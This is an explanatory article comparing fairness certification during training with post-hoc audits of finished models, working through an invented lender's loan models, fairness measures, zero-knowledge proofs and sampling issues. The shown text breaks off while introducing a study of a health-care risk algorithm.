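# Certifying fairness during training or auditing the finished model, and why an auditor's test data can mislead

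## What a fairness check measures and when it can be made

Organisations use machine-learning models, programs that learn a decision rule from past cases, to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or extra medical care. A fairness check tests whether such a model treats different groups alike or treats similar individuals alike. Some checks are already compulsory. New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and every year afterwards, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a survey of audit laws (Cen and Alur, 2024).

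Researchers disagree about when to check a model for fairness. A company can produce evidence while it trains the model, or an outside auditor can test the finished model. The company can also commit to a final version of the model and then prove something about its behaviour on cases the company did not choose. The timing matters because any fairness figure is calculated on a particular set of data, and each of these checks uses a different set.

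### From old loan files to live decisions

Calder, an invented lender, uses a model to approve or refuse personal loans. Its process roughly follows the general machine learning steps set out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019). Calder collects old loan files, each with some facts about the borrower (income, debts, years in the same job) and a label recording whether that borrower repaid. It keeps some of the files back and trains several candidate models on the rest. It picks the best candidate and measures its accuracy on the files it kept back. The model outputs a score, so someone at Calder has to choose the cut-off above which an applicant gets a loan. Calder then uses the model on applicants whose files it has never seen.

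A training certificate is evidence, produced during training, that the training procedure limited unfairness. A post-hoc audit examines the finished model. It can take place before launch, using hypothetical applicants if necessary, or it can review decisions Calder has already made. The cut-off counts as part of the finished model because moving it changes who gets a loan, even without retraining. Once the model is live, its decisions on real applicants can also be checked as they come in.

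Unfairness can be corrected at much the same stages as it can be checked. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes methods that transform the data before training, methods that constrain the training itself, and methods that adjust the finished model, typically by giving each group its own cut-off. Constraining the training can preserve the most accuracy, but it requires access to the raw data and the training process. Adjusting afterwards works on any model, but it openly treats group membership as a reason for the decision.

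### Three measures of fairness

The simplest measure compares approval rates. The demographic parity gap between groups A and B is

gap = | Pr(approved, given group A) − Pr(approved, given group B) |

and a model with a gap of zero satisfies demographic parity.

Suppose 1,500 people apply to Calder, 1,000 from group A and 500 from group B. Suppose also that we know who would repay: 800 in group A and 300 in group B. Calder has two candidate models.

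| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (500 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: approved among those who would repay | 720 of 800 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Model 1: approved among those who would default | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| **Model 1: approved in all** | **760 (76%)** | **310 (62%)** |
| Model 2: approved among those who would repay | 680 of 800 (85%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Model 2: approved among those who would default | 20 of 200 (10%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |
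| **Model 2: approved in all** | **700 (70%)** | **350 (70%)** |

Model 1 has a gap of 76 − 62 = 14 percentage points. Whether that is too large depends on the tolerance. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) compares the gap with a publicly fixed threshold, and Model 1 would fail if that threshold were 10 points. Others divide the rates instead of subtracting them. The ratio is 62 / 76, or about 0.82, so Model 1 would pass a test that requires at least 0.8, the figure some writers connect with the "80 percent rule" in American discrimination law.

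Model 2 has a gap of zero, but it is hard to call fair. It approves more than half of the people in group B who would default, compared with a tenth of those in group A, and it still rejects a larger share of group B's good borrowers. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raised this objection to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. A model with little training data on group B can do this without anyone intending it. About 31% of the group B borrowers whom Model 2 approves go on to default, compared with 3% in group A, which leaves group B with a worse credit record.

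Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalized odds instead, which compares people with the same outcome:

Pr(approved, given would repay and group A) = Pr(approved, given would repay and group B)

Pr(approved, given would default and group A) = Pr(approved, given would default and group B)

The first line requires the groups to have equal true-positive rates, and the second requires equal false-positive rates. Lenders often label default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the two terms, so it helps to check which convention a document follows. Model 1 satisfies both lines exactly, with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20% in each group, while Model 2 satisfies neither.

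Could a better Model 3 pass on both measures? Not with these applicants, unless the model is useless. A group's approval rate is its true-positive rate times the share who would repay, plus its false-positive rate times the share who would default. If the groups have equal true-positive and false-positive rates, subtracting one approval rate from the other leaves

gap = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × (A's repayment share − B's repayment share)

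in absolute value. For Model 1 that is (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.14, the 14 points from before. The product is zero only if both groups repay at the same rate or if the model approves good and bad borrowers equally often. *Classification* contains a general proof for any yes-or-no outcome. An instruction to "be fair" is therefore incomplete until somebody names the measure.

Real credit data show the same conflict. The chapter uses American credit scores from 2003, published by the Federal Reserve, for about 174,000 people. With cut-offs that gave every racial group the same approval rate, the false-positive rate for Black borrowers was more than three times the rate for Asian borrowers.

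Requiring equalized odds can make predictions worse for some people, because when groups repay at different rates, the most accurate model will generally have unequal error rates. The argument for the measure is that unequal error rates show whom the mistakes harm most, and that reporting them gives the lender a reason to collect better data on the group it misjudges. The result also depends on what counts as repaying. Under the Federal Reserve's label, people counted as bad risks if, among other things, they fell 90 days late on a single account. And Calder never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an auditor computing equalized odds has to get those outcomes from somewhere else or estimate them, whereas the demographic parity gap requires only decisions and group membership.

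Individual fairness compares individuals rather than group averages. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) start from a distance between people, a number that measures how different two applicants are for the purpose of the decision. They require the applicants' chances of approval to differ by no more than that distance. If Calder's applicants Ruth and Imran are 0.05 apart, their chances may differ by at most five percentage points.

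*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses a local version that suits a finished model with yes-or-no answers. It takes one applicant and calculates how far ordinary facts such as income and debts can change, with group membership free to take any value, before the decision might flip. The larger that distance, the fairer the model is to that applicant, and each applicant can have their own certificate.

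Individual fairness depends on a distance between applicants, which somebody has to choose. Dwork and colleagues called justifying that choice one of the most challenging parts of their framework and imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would supply the distance. They also proved that individual fairness guarantees roughly equal approval rates only when the two groups, taken as wholes, are already close under the chosen distance, so it does not replace a group measure. If group B earns less and the distance counts income, Calder can treat every pair of similar applicants alike and still have a large gap in approval rates between the groups.

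### Training data, test set and people judged

The phrase "test data" often causes confusion because engineers and auditors use it differently. The engineers who built Calder's model mean the company files they kept out of training. An auditor means whatever cases the auditor runs through the model, which might come from the company, a public dataset or a program that generates imaginary applicants. Neither set has to resemble current loan applicants.

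Suppose Calder trained its model on the files of people who borrowed at its branches over the past ten years, and the auditor tests it on a national credit dataset. Today's applicants come through a phone app, and they are younger and have shorter credit histories. Suresh and Guttag mainly distinguish between the population whose data a company uses to develop its model, including for training and testing, and the population it uses the model on. They point out that the two aren't guaranteed to match. Data that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or even Boston thirty years later.

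The formula for the gap shows how much this can matter. Keep Model 1 exactly as it is, approving 90% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in either group, and let 80% of group A repay everywhere. Only group B's repayment share varies: 70% in the training data, 60% in the auditor's test set, 50% among the people applying through the app. The gap is then 7 points on the training data, 14 on the test set and 21 for the people judged. With a 10-point limit the model passes on the first and fails on the other two, and every one of these figures is correct. (In practice the error rates would move as well, so the real differences could be smaller or larger than this.)

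An auditor's data may therefore fail to represent either the training data or the people the model is used on. The Alan Turing Institute's *Pioneering new approaches to verifying the fairness of AI models* lists the first risk as a weakness of auditing finished models. That is a reasonable worry if the aim is to find out whether the company trained its model properly. But somebody whom Calder refused through the app is concerned with the second. An auditor whose test set looked like the app's users, and nothing like the old branch files, would have found the 21-point gap that she faces.

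### Seeing inside a model, and proving things without showing them

With black-box access, an auditor can only send applications to Calder's model and see its answers. Cen and Alur compare this to the way most people use a search engine. White-box access opens up the model itself. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) say it includes the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), its internal activity and the freedom to train it further. Grey-box access gives only some of this. The paper uses "outside-the-box access" for access to the material around the model, such as code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. Usage varies, and by a white-box audit Franzese and colleagues mean one where the company hands over its training data along with the model.

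An auditor with black-box access can compute the group measures from the model's answers, provided somebody supplies the group memberships and repayment records. Demographic parity and equalized odds depend only on each person's group, decision and outcome. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions and outcomes, eight counts are enough to compute both measures, and all eight can be worked out for each model from the table above. But the counts don't show what caused the gap. The same 14 points could come from a lender that deliberately marks group B down, or from differences in income that existed long before anyone applied. The auditor also can't learn from the answers how Calder trained the model, which is what a training certificate describes.

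Companies are reluctant to let outsiders inspect their models because the models are often trade secrets and the files contain customers' private information. Two cryptographic tools help with this.

A commitment is a short string of characters that Calder computes from its model and gives to the auditor. It works like a locked box to which only Calder has the key. The auditor cannot see the model inside, which cryptographers call hiding, and Calder can no longer change it, which they call binding. Any later proof therefore has to be about the model Calder committed to at the start.

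A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For example, a woman has two socks, one red and one green but otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend suspects they are the same colour. The friend shows her one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, swaps the socks or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. She can see the colours, so she is always right. If the socks were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the friend has good reason to believe that the socks differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

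Calder might claim that "the model in the box has a gap below 10 points on these 1,500 files". If the claim is true, Calder can convince the auditor without revealing any of the model's weights, and the chance of convincing the auditor of a false claim is negligible. Franzese and colleagues note that proving a computation this way often takes orders of magnitude more computation than running it. In tests on a German credit dataset, Yadav and colleagues needed a little over a minute on average to produce one applicant's individual-fairness certificate, even with a very small neural network.

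A proof of this kind shows that the arithmetic is correct, but it would be just as valid if the 1,500 files resembled nobody who has ever applied to Calder. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how to deal with that choice of files. In *Confidential-PROFITT*, Ali Shahin Shamsabadi's team wants the company to certify the training procedure itself, because an audit's result can depend heavily on which test samples the auditor chooses. Cen and Alur want auditors to have at least black-box access to the finished model, because testing its answers works however the company built it. A third group wants the company to seal its model and then prove it fair on cases the company doesn't control. In *AudiFair*, Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) propose using test cases generated in the open before launch. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, Franzese,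 Shamsabadi and colleagues propose using the applications that arrive once the model is in use.

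## The case for certifying fairness during training

Shamsabadi's team objects to post-hoc audits both because the auditor chooses the test samples and because the auditor may need to see the model or its training data, which breaks confidentiality. In *Confidential-PROFITT*, the team argues that if the learning algorithm limits unfairness, the resulting model's unfairness is also limited, and nobody has to choose a test set.

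Calder's Model 1 supports the complaint about samples, because the same model passed a 10-point limit on one set of people and failed it on two others. Calder can control how it trains a model, but not which cases an auditor will use to test it.

A company can also use a certificate to answer an accusation that an audit can't settle. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues describe a company that offers a loan-approval model and is accused of neglecting fairness safeguards. The company may then have to prove that it followed the right specification. Measuring the model's decisions doesn't prove this, because the gap between groups can be large or small whether or not the lender was careful.

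The complaint about confidentiality is a weaker argument for certifying during training. Cryptography can also keep a finished model secret while somebody checks it, as FairProof does for individual fairness, so Calder doesn't need a training certificate to protect its trade secrets. The main arguments are therefore that certifying during training avoids the auditor's choice of samples, and the claim that a limit applied during training carries over to the finished model's decisions. Decision trees are the easiest place to see how that might work.

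### How a decision tree sorts people

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. In Calder's tree, the first question might be whether an applicant earns more than £30,000, and the next question for higher earners might be whether they have held their job for more than a certain time. Each question is called a node. The questions end at a leaf, and everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same decision.

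The training algorithm, rather than anyone at Calder, chooses the questions. It starts with all the old loan files, tries many possible questions, and keeps the one that best separates borrowers who repaid from borrowers who defaulted. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups of files that the question produced.

To compare questions, the algorithm can use information gain, which measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty. If a share p of the borrowers in a pile repaid, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

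H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when exactly half repaid and 0 when all or none did. The information gain of a question is the entropy of the original pile minus the average entropy of the two piles the question produces, weighted by their sizes.

The formula works for any label with two values. If the label is group membership instead of repayment, the gain measures how much a question reveals about a borrower's group, which can be a lot even if the question doesn't mention the group.

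Suppose 100 past borrowers, 50 from each group, reach a node of Calder's tree, and half of the 100 repaid. The algorithm compares two questions, each of which would send 50 people down each branch.

| | Earns over £30,000? | No missed payment in the past year? |
|---|---|---|
| Group A / group B among those answering yes | 40 / 10 | 26 / 24 |
| Group A / group B among those answering no | 10 / 40 | 24 / 26 |
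| **Information gain about group** | **0.28 bits** | **0.001 bits** |
| Repaid, among those answering yes | 42 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Repaid, among those answering no | 8 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| **Information gain about repayment** | **0.37 bits** | **0.20 bits** |

Before either question is asked, the groups are evenly mixed, so the entropy of group membership is 1 bit. The income question splits people into two piles that are each 80% one group. Their entropy is 0.72 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The question about missed payments produces piles that are each 52% one group. Their entropy is 0.999 bits, so the answer gives almost no information about group membership.

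Ordinary training picks the income question because it predicts repayment better. If the tree stopped there and approved everyone who answered yes, it would approve 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 points. Using the question about missed payments instead would produce approval rates of 52% and 48%, a gap of 4 points.

### Capping what each question reveals about group

*Confidential-PROFITT* limits the information gain about the protected attribute (here, group membership) at every node. A cap of 0.01 bits rules out the income question, so Calder's algorithm must use missed payments instead.

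The cap reduces accuracy somewhat. Approving the borrowers who answered yes and refusing the rest would have been right for 84 of the 100 people with the income question, and is right for 76 with the other question. The cap would reduce accuracy very little at a node where a permitted question predicts repayment nearly as well as the forbidden one. The total loss of accuracy therefore depends on how closely the useful facts in the files correlate with group membership.

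A cap is one of several ways to build a fair tree. Stempel (2025), in *Exploring the Design Space of Fair Tree Learning Algorithms*, also considers growing separate trees for the outcome and the protected attribute, so that information about one doesn't constrain the choices made for the other. Another approach subtracts part of each question's gain about group from its gain about repayment and picks the question with the highest score. In Calder's case, subtracting half the gain about group gives the income question 0.23 and the other question 0.20, so the income question is still chosen. A sufficiently predictive question can outweigh this penalty, but it can't be chosen if it exceeds a cap. A cap is also easier to certify, since an auditor only has to know that every node stayed below one public number.

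For equalized odds, Calder would need to measure a question's information gain about group membership separately among borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted, because a question might split the two groups evenly overall and still separate the group A borrowers who repaid from the group B borrowers who repaid.

Calder then has to convince the auditor that it respected the cap, and it can do so without showing its tree or its files. It first commits to both. According to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), *Confidential-PROFITT* then proves that the committed tree is a valid and fair result for the committed training data, rather than proving each step of the training. This is much less work because the gain about group at any node depends on only four numbers, the counts of people from each group who take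 each branch.

Shamsabadi's team tested the method on four public datasets that fairness researchers often use. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants in Florida, Communities and Crime describes American towns and their crime rates, Default Credit covers credit-card customers in Taiwan, and Adult contains American census data used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Capping the gain at each node reduced the unfairness of the final trees, and a company could certify its tree in less than two minutes. Both results held for demographic parity and for equalized odds. The team also extended the method to ensembles, which combine the predictions of many trees.

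### From the cap to the gap

Those experiments are the evidence that a cap on each node reduces the gap in the final decisions. The idea makes intuitive sense, but each cap applies to a single question, and small differences can add up across the whole tree.

Suppose a tree asks ten questions, and 52% of group A and 48% of group B answer yes to each one, regardless of their earlier answers. Each question has a gain of about 0.001 bits and would alone produce a gap of 4 points. If the tree approves everyone with at least six yeses, it approves about 43% of group A and 33% of group B. The gap is now nearly 10 points, although the gain at every node is far below a cap of 0.01.

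Information theory puts a ceiling on this growth. The information that the leaves carry about group equals the sum of the gains at all the nodes, with each gain weighted by the share of people who reach that node. If the two groups are equally large, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality then gives

gap ≤ 1.18 × √(total gain in bits)

For the ten-question tree, the total is at most 0.0115 bits, so the gap can't exceed about 13 points, which is not far above the actual gap of 10. If every node had a gain of 0.01 bits, the ceiling for ten questions would be 37 points. An auditor who knows only the cap therefore knows rather little about the gap, and would at least want to know the tree's depth too.

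The ceiling also applies only to the files used in the calculation, which Calder chose. Franzese and colleagues object that a certificate about a fixed set of data can't guarantee fairness once the data shift. The Alan Turing Institute reported that the *Confidential-PROFITT* team was developing similar certificates for the collection of training data and for the model's deployment.

Calder could take a simpler route by committing to the finished tree and the training files and proving the gap on those files directly. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* describes a similar approach, a proof that a secret tree satisfies a given fairness constraint. Such a proof would give the auditor the figure they care about, whereas a cap provides evidence that the company kept its algorithm from sorting people by group at any point during training. Which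 is more useful depends on whether the dispute is about the result or about how the company behaved.

### Proving that training followed the rules

A cap on information gain only makes sense for trees. A more general approach is for a company to prove that it ran its training algorithm correctly, whatever the algorithm is. Garg and colleagues call this a zero-knowledge proof of training. The company commits to a dataset and a model, and proves that running a public algorithm on the dataset produces the model. The auditor knows the settings, such as the number of training steps, but not the data or the model.

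Calder could also use the commitments later to prove that a particular refusal came from the committed model, which would stop it from certifying one model and using another. It could likewise prove that the committed dataset contains certain examples.

Garg and colleagues built such a proof for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted facts about an applicant and turns the total into a probability. They used a 4 GB dataset of 262,144 records, each with 1,024 features. Training took about one second. The proof took 518 seconds and checks on the data took another 3,690, about 70 minutes in total. This excludes a preparatory phase, independent of the data and the model, that they didn't time. The auditor needed less than half a minute to verify the proof. The checks on the data don't depend on the model, so a company that trains a second model on the same data can reuse them.

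Part of the slowdown comes from the arithmetic. Training normally uses decimal numbers, while these proofs work with whole numbers from a fixed range. After every multiplication, the company has to round the result and prove that it rounded correctly. Running the training in this arithmetic, even without producing the proof, took 11.5 seconds instead of one. This was still an improvement on an earlier attempt at a linear model by other researchers, which ran out of memory with just 2,000 training points.

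Other researchers have extended proofs of training to neural networks. One system, zkDL, takes less than a second to prove training on each batch of 64 examples for an eight-layer network with ten million parameters, according to the literature review in *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, a single pass over 30,000 loan files would take under eight minutes, but training usually needs many passes.

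ZKBoost covers models built with XGBoost, a widely used program that builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the trees before it. XGBoost does very well on tables of facts about people or transactions, and it is common in finance, including among lenders. A proof that repeated the training would take a great deal of computation, so ZKBoost checks the finished trees from the bottom up. It sends every training record down each tree, adds up the relevant statistics from the leaves to the top, and confirms that each question was the best one available. It can check the trees in parallel, even though the company had to build them in order.

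Here are the times for several kinds of model. The researchers used different machines, so the comparison is a rough one.

| Model and training data | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|
| Decision trees with a fairness cap, four public datasets | Under 2 minutes |
| Logistic regression, 262,144 records | About 70 minutes |
| XGBoost, 100 trees, 569 breast cancer records | 19 minutes (32 on a slower network) |
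| XGBoost, 100 trees, 30,001 credit-card records | 22 minutes (38 on a slower network) |
| XGBoost, 100 trees, tens of thousands of records of forest cover | 53 minutes (93 on a slower network) |

The credit-card data have more than fifty times as many records as the cancer data, yet the proof took only about three minutes longer. The number of trees affects proof time far more, because the time grows in direct proportion to it. ZKBoost changes XGBoost slightly, replacing decimal numbers with scaled whole numbers, but accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the standard version. A more serious obstacle may be the amount of data sent between company and auditor, which came to 61 GB for the credit-card model.

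ZKBoost also needs the auditor to take part while the company produces the proof. Calder would have to repeat the process with every regulator, court or consumer group that wanted to check its model. With the non-interactive proof for fair decision trees, the company sends a single message that anybody can verify at any time. This proof needs less communication than earlier proofs of fairness but takes longer to produce. Sparrow, an earlier system that proves the training of ordinary trees and random forests, also allows public verification. Melissaris and colleagues compared Sparrow with a simplified version of their own protocol on a random forest of 64 trees and 262,144 records. Sparrow took 155 minutes and theirs took 26.

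Like any security software, proofs of training can contain mistakes. Melissaris and colleagues found gaps in earlier systems that a dishonest company could exploit, and closed them by checking that every intermediate number stays within its proper range. They also made the training deterministic, so the company has no random choices to influence.

The argument for certifying the training process is stronger for privacy than for fairness. *Confidential-DPproof* deals with differentially private training, which adds noise so that no single person's record can affect the model very much. An auditor who tests a finished model for privacy has to attack it and see what leaks. If the attacks fail, a better one might still succeed, so this kind of audit can disprove a claim of privacy but can't establish it. A proof that the training was done as claimed avoids this problem, but it is slow to produce: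 certifying an image classifier that reached 91% accuracy took about 100 hours. A fairness audit doesn't have the same limitation. With enough representative cases, an auditor can estimate the gap and say with reasonable confidence whether it is above or below 10 points.

A proof of training also doesn't certify fairness unless the training algorithm itself limits unfairness. ZKBoost certifies training with ordinary XGBoost, which sets no such limit, so Calder could prove that it had followed the standard procedure and still end up with Model 2.

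### Putting a price on unfairness

The usual way to build fairness into training is to constrain the algorithm. It then looks for the model with the fewest errors among those whose fairness gap is below some tolerance, rather than among all models.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* how to do this with nearly any existing training method. Their algorithm trains a model with a penalty on the gap. If the gap is still too large, it raises the penalty and trains again. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2023) uses a related method, dual ascent, to train boosted trees under fairness constraints, so a method of this kind exists for the models that ZKBoost certifies.

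A penalty on the gap in approval rates changes how training weighs each decision. Calder has 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and the model approves group A more often. Suppose training minimizes the share of all 1,500 decisions that are wrong, plus 0.1 times the gap. If each wrong decision counts as 1, approving one more person from group A adds a penalty of 0.15, because it widens the gap. Approving one more person from group B reduces the penalty by 0.30, which is twice as much because group B is half the size and each approval moves its rate twice as far.

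Without the fairness penalty, the model should approve anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. With it, the cut-off rises to 57.5% for group A and falls to 35% for group B. If Calder hides group membership from the model, training can't explicitly set two cut-offs, so it will shift weight among facts that differ between the groups, such as income or address. It can do this because the constraint applies only to the approval rates, not to how the algorithm achieves them.

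The method generally produces a mixture of several models, and the company picks one at random for each decision. Two applicants with identical files may therefore get different answers, which is hard to explain to the one who was refused.

A bigger problem is that the algorithm measures the gap only on the training files. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the gap also stays close to the tolerance on new people from the same population, with a margin of error that shrinks as the number of cases from each group grows. The margin is larger when the algorithm can choose from a richer set of models, because a flexible model may satisfy the constraint by fitting quirks in the training files. Ferry (2023) notes in *Addressing Interpretability Fairness & Privacy in Machine Learning Through Combinatorial Optimization Methods* that fairness often doesn't generalise well beyond the training sample.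 So a constraint that holds perfectly during training may fail on the next batch of applicants, even if the applicant population hasn't changed.

### An algorithm that can refuse to answer

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, addressed this by letting the algorithm decline to return a model. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The user says what counts as unacceptable behaviour and how often the algorithm may get it wrong. For Calder this could be

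Pr(the algorithm returns a model whose gap is above 10 points) ≤ 0.05

The algorithm divides the company's files into two parts. It uses the first part to look for an accurate model that also seems likely to pass a fairness test, a step called candidate selection. It then runs that test, called the safety test, on the second part, which played no role in choosing the candidate. The test calculates an upper limit on the candidate's true gap, allowing for chance variation in the data. If the limit is within the tolerance, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

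Suppose Calder has set aside 1,000 files from group A and 500 from group B, and the candidate's approval rates on them are 6 points apart. That looks comfortably below 10. But both rates are estimates. One simple formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the margin of error for a group of n people as

margin = √(ln 80 / 2n)

The 80 comes from dividing the permitted 5% among four possible errors, since either group's true rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. The margins are 4.7 points for group A and 6.6 for group B, so the true gap could be as large as 6 + 4.7 + 6.6 = 17.3 points, and the algorithm returns no solution. With ten times as many files and the same measured gap, the true gap could be at most 9.6 points, and Calder would get its model. Thomas and colleagues also used Student's t-test, which needs fewer files but relies on an approximation.

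"No solution found" can mean that every accurate model is unfair, or only that there isn't enough data to tell. A company with few customers from a minority group may get this result often. That is inconvenient, but an ordinary algorithm given the same data would return a model with no warning that it might be unfair.

The best-known demonstration used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters from nine entrance exam scores. Predictions counted as fair if their average error was about the same for men and women. Standard methods predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women, so a university that used them to choose students would have favoured men. The Seldonian algorithms kept the difference in average error within the limit but were slightly less accurate. When they had little data, they often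 returned no solution.

This is an improvement on a constraint that holds only for the training files, but it weakens the case against testing, because the safety test is itself a test on a sample. Candidate selection makes a pass more likely, but the guarantee comes only from the held-out files. If an outside auditor took a model that Calder had trained without considering fairness and applied the same formula to the same number of files from the same population, the result would be just as strong. A Seldonian algorithm therefore still has the dependence on test samples that *Confidential-PROFITT* criticizes, but it measures the part that comes from chance and returns a model only if the model passes.

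The 5% also applies to only one run. A company that keeps adjusting its candidate model and testing it on the same held-out files will eventually pass by luck, so it needs new files after each failure. And because the company supplies the files, somebody still has to check whether the people in them resemble those the model will judge.

### A limit on every later model

The methods described so far each certify one model. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) certifies the data, so the guarantee covers any model that anyone later trains on them. In the paper's setting, a data producer, such as a credit bureau, processes the files, and data consumers, such as lenders, train models on the result. The producer can't control the lenders, some of whom may not care about fairness or may even want to discriminate.

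FARE uses a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells. It then replaces each person's file with the number of their cell, so a lender can't tell two people in the same cell apart. Suppose the bureau has three cells:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Share of group B | 30% | 35% | 35% |

A lender who wanted the largest possible gap would approve everyone in cell 1 and refuse everyone in cell 3. The approval rates would then differ by 10 points, whatever the lender did with cell 2. No model that uses only the cell number can produce a larger gap.

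There is a neat connection between this limit and guessing. Imagine somebody who sees only a person's cell and tries to guess their group. Average their success rate on group A and their success rate on group B. Then

largest possible gap = 2 × (best possible average success rate) − 1

In the example, the best strategy is to guess A for cells 1 and 2 and B for cell 3. It is right for 75% of group A and 35% of group B, an average of 55%, so the largest gap is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. If the cells carry no information about group, no strategy can average more than 50%, and the largest gap is zero.

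Earlier researchers knew this formula but had trouble using it, because nobody can work out the best possible guesser when the processed files can take infinitely many values. Some methods trained a guesser and treated its failure as a sign of fairness, though a stronger guesser might have succeeded. Later work showed that these methods often greatly overestimated how fair their data were. With a small number of cells, the best guesser is easy to find, because the best guess for each cell is the group that is overrepresented there.

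The bureau must still estimate the shares from a finite number of people. FARE therefore replaces each estimate with a cautious upper limit, and the certificate holds with a high probability that the producer chooses in advance. FARE makes no assumptions about what the population looks like or what kind of model the lender will use. In tests on several real datasets, the certified limits were often comparable to the uncertified gaps measured with earlier methods, and sometimes lower. Jovanović and colleagues concentrate on demographic parity, but they also adapt the method to equalized odds by applying it separately to people with each outcome.

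Grouping people into cells loses detail. Two people in the same cell may have very different chances of repaying, and a lender who sees only the cell can't act on the difference. More cells would help the lender, but each would contain fewer people, so the estimates would be less certain and the certificate weaker.

FARE is probably the best argument for acting before a model exists. A post-hoc audit can show that Calder's current model has a gap below 10 points, but Calder may replace that model next month, and then the auditor has to start again. A FARE certificate would cover the replacement too, as long as Calder used only the cell numbers. But the certificate still depends on a representative sample. If the bureau's files contain few people like those who apply through Calder's app, its estimates of who falls into each cell may be wrong for them, and the true limit could be well above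 10 points.

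## The case for auditing the finished model

Applicants deal with the finished model, however carefully Calder trained it. A post-hoc audit measures how that model treats people.

### How a post-hoc audit works

The auditor starts by choosing a population, a measure and a threshold. For Calder these might be everyone who applied through the app in the past six months, the demographic parity gap, and a limit of 10 points. The auditor then needs cases from that population that include each person's group. If Calder never asked applicants for their group, the auditor has to get it from another source or estimate it.

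Next, the auditor either sends the cases to the model or collects decisions it has already made. Past decisions show what happened to real applicants. Sending cases lets the auditor test cases that haven't come up yet, such as applicants from a town where Calder plans to start lending.

The auditor can then estimate the gap by subtraction, but must make another choice to reach a verdict. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 applications from group A and 500 from group B, and measures a gap of 14 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margins of error as before, 4.7 and 6.6 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 2.7 to 25.3 points. Because that range extends both below and above the 10-point limit, the measurement alone doesn't settle whether Calder has broken it.

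Cen and Alur treat this as a hypothesis test, which starts from a presumption and drops it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the presumption is that Calder complies, the auditor has to show that the gap is above 10 points, and 14 isn't enough. If Calder has to prove its model fair, it must show that the gap is below 10, which it can't do either. So with the same data, Calder passes under the first rule and fails under the second. Cen and Alur compare this choice of rule to the burden of proof in court, and somebody has to make it before the audit starts.

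Finally, the auditor reports the result. Casper and colleagues want every report to state the auditor's access and methods, because readers can't otherwise tell how much to trust a passing result.

### Testing any model, with or without permission

Researchers have to design a new proof of training for each kind of model, but an auditor can send the same 1,500 applications to a decision tree, a neural network or whatever model Calder uses next month. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car, which doesn't require taking the engine apart.

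They also argue that an auditor has to examine the trained model to establish how it behaves. The same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on the settings and the algorithm, and so can the same training procedure. An auditor who has seen only the data or the procedure can spot warning signs but can't work out Calder's approval rates.

Models are also easier to test than people. To audit a company's human recruiters in the same way, an auditor would have to give them all a set of test applications, and they might not judge these as they normally would. A model can assess thousands of test applications, and the auditor can repeat the test after every update.

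Outsiders can sometimes audit a finished model without the company's consent, as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did with commercial face-analysis programs in *Gender Shades* (2018). They can also bring in data the company never used, and the best-known example of this comes from American health care.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, these algorithms assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

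The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the algorithm, and had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, including their self-reported race. They had the algorithm's risk scores, the insurance claims it used as inputs, and the outcome it was trained to predict. They also had diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure readings and medical costs, so they could see how ill each patient turned out to be.

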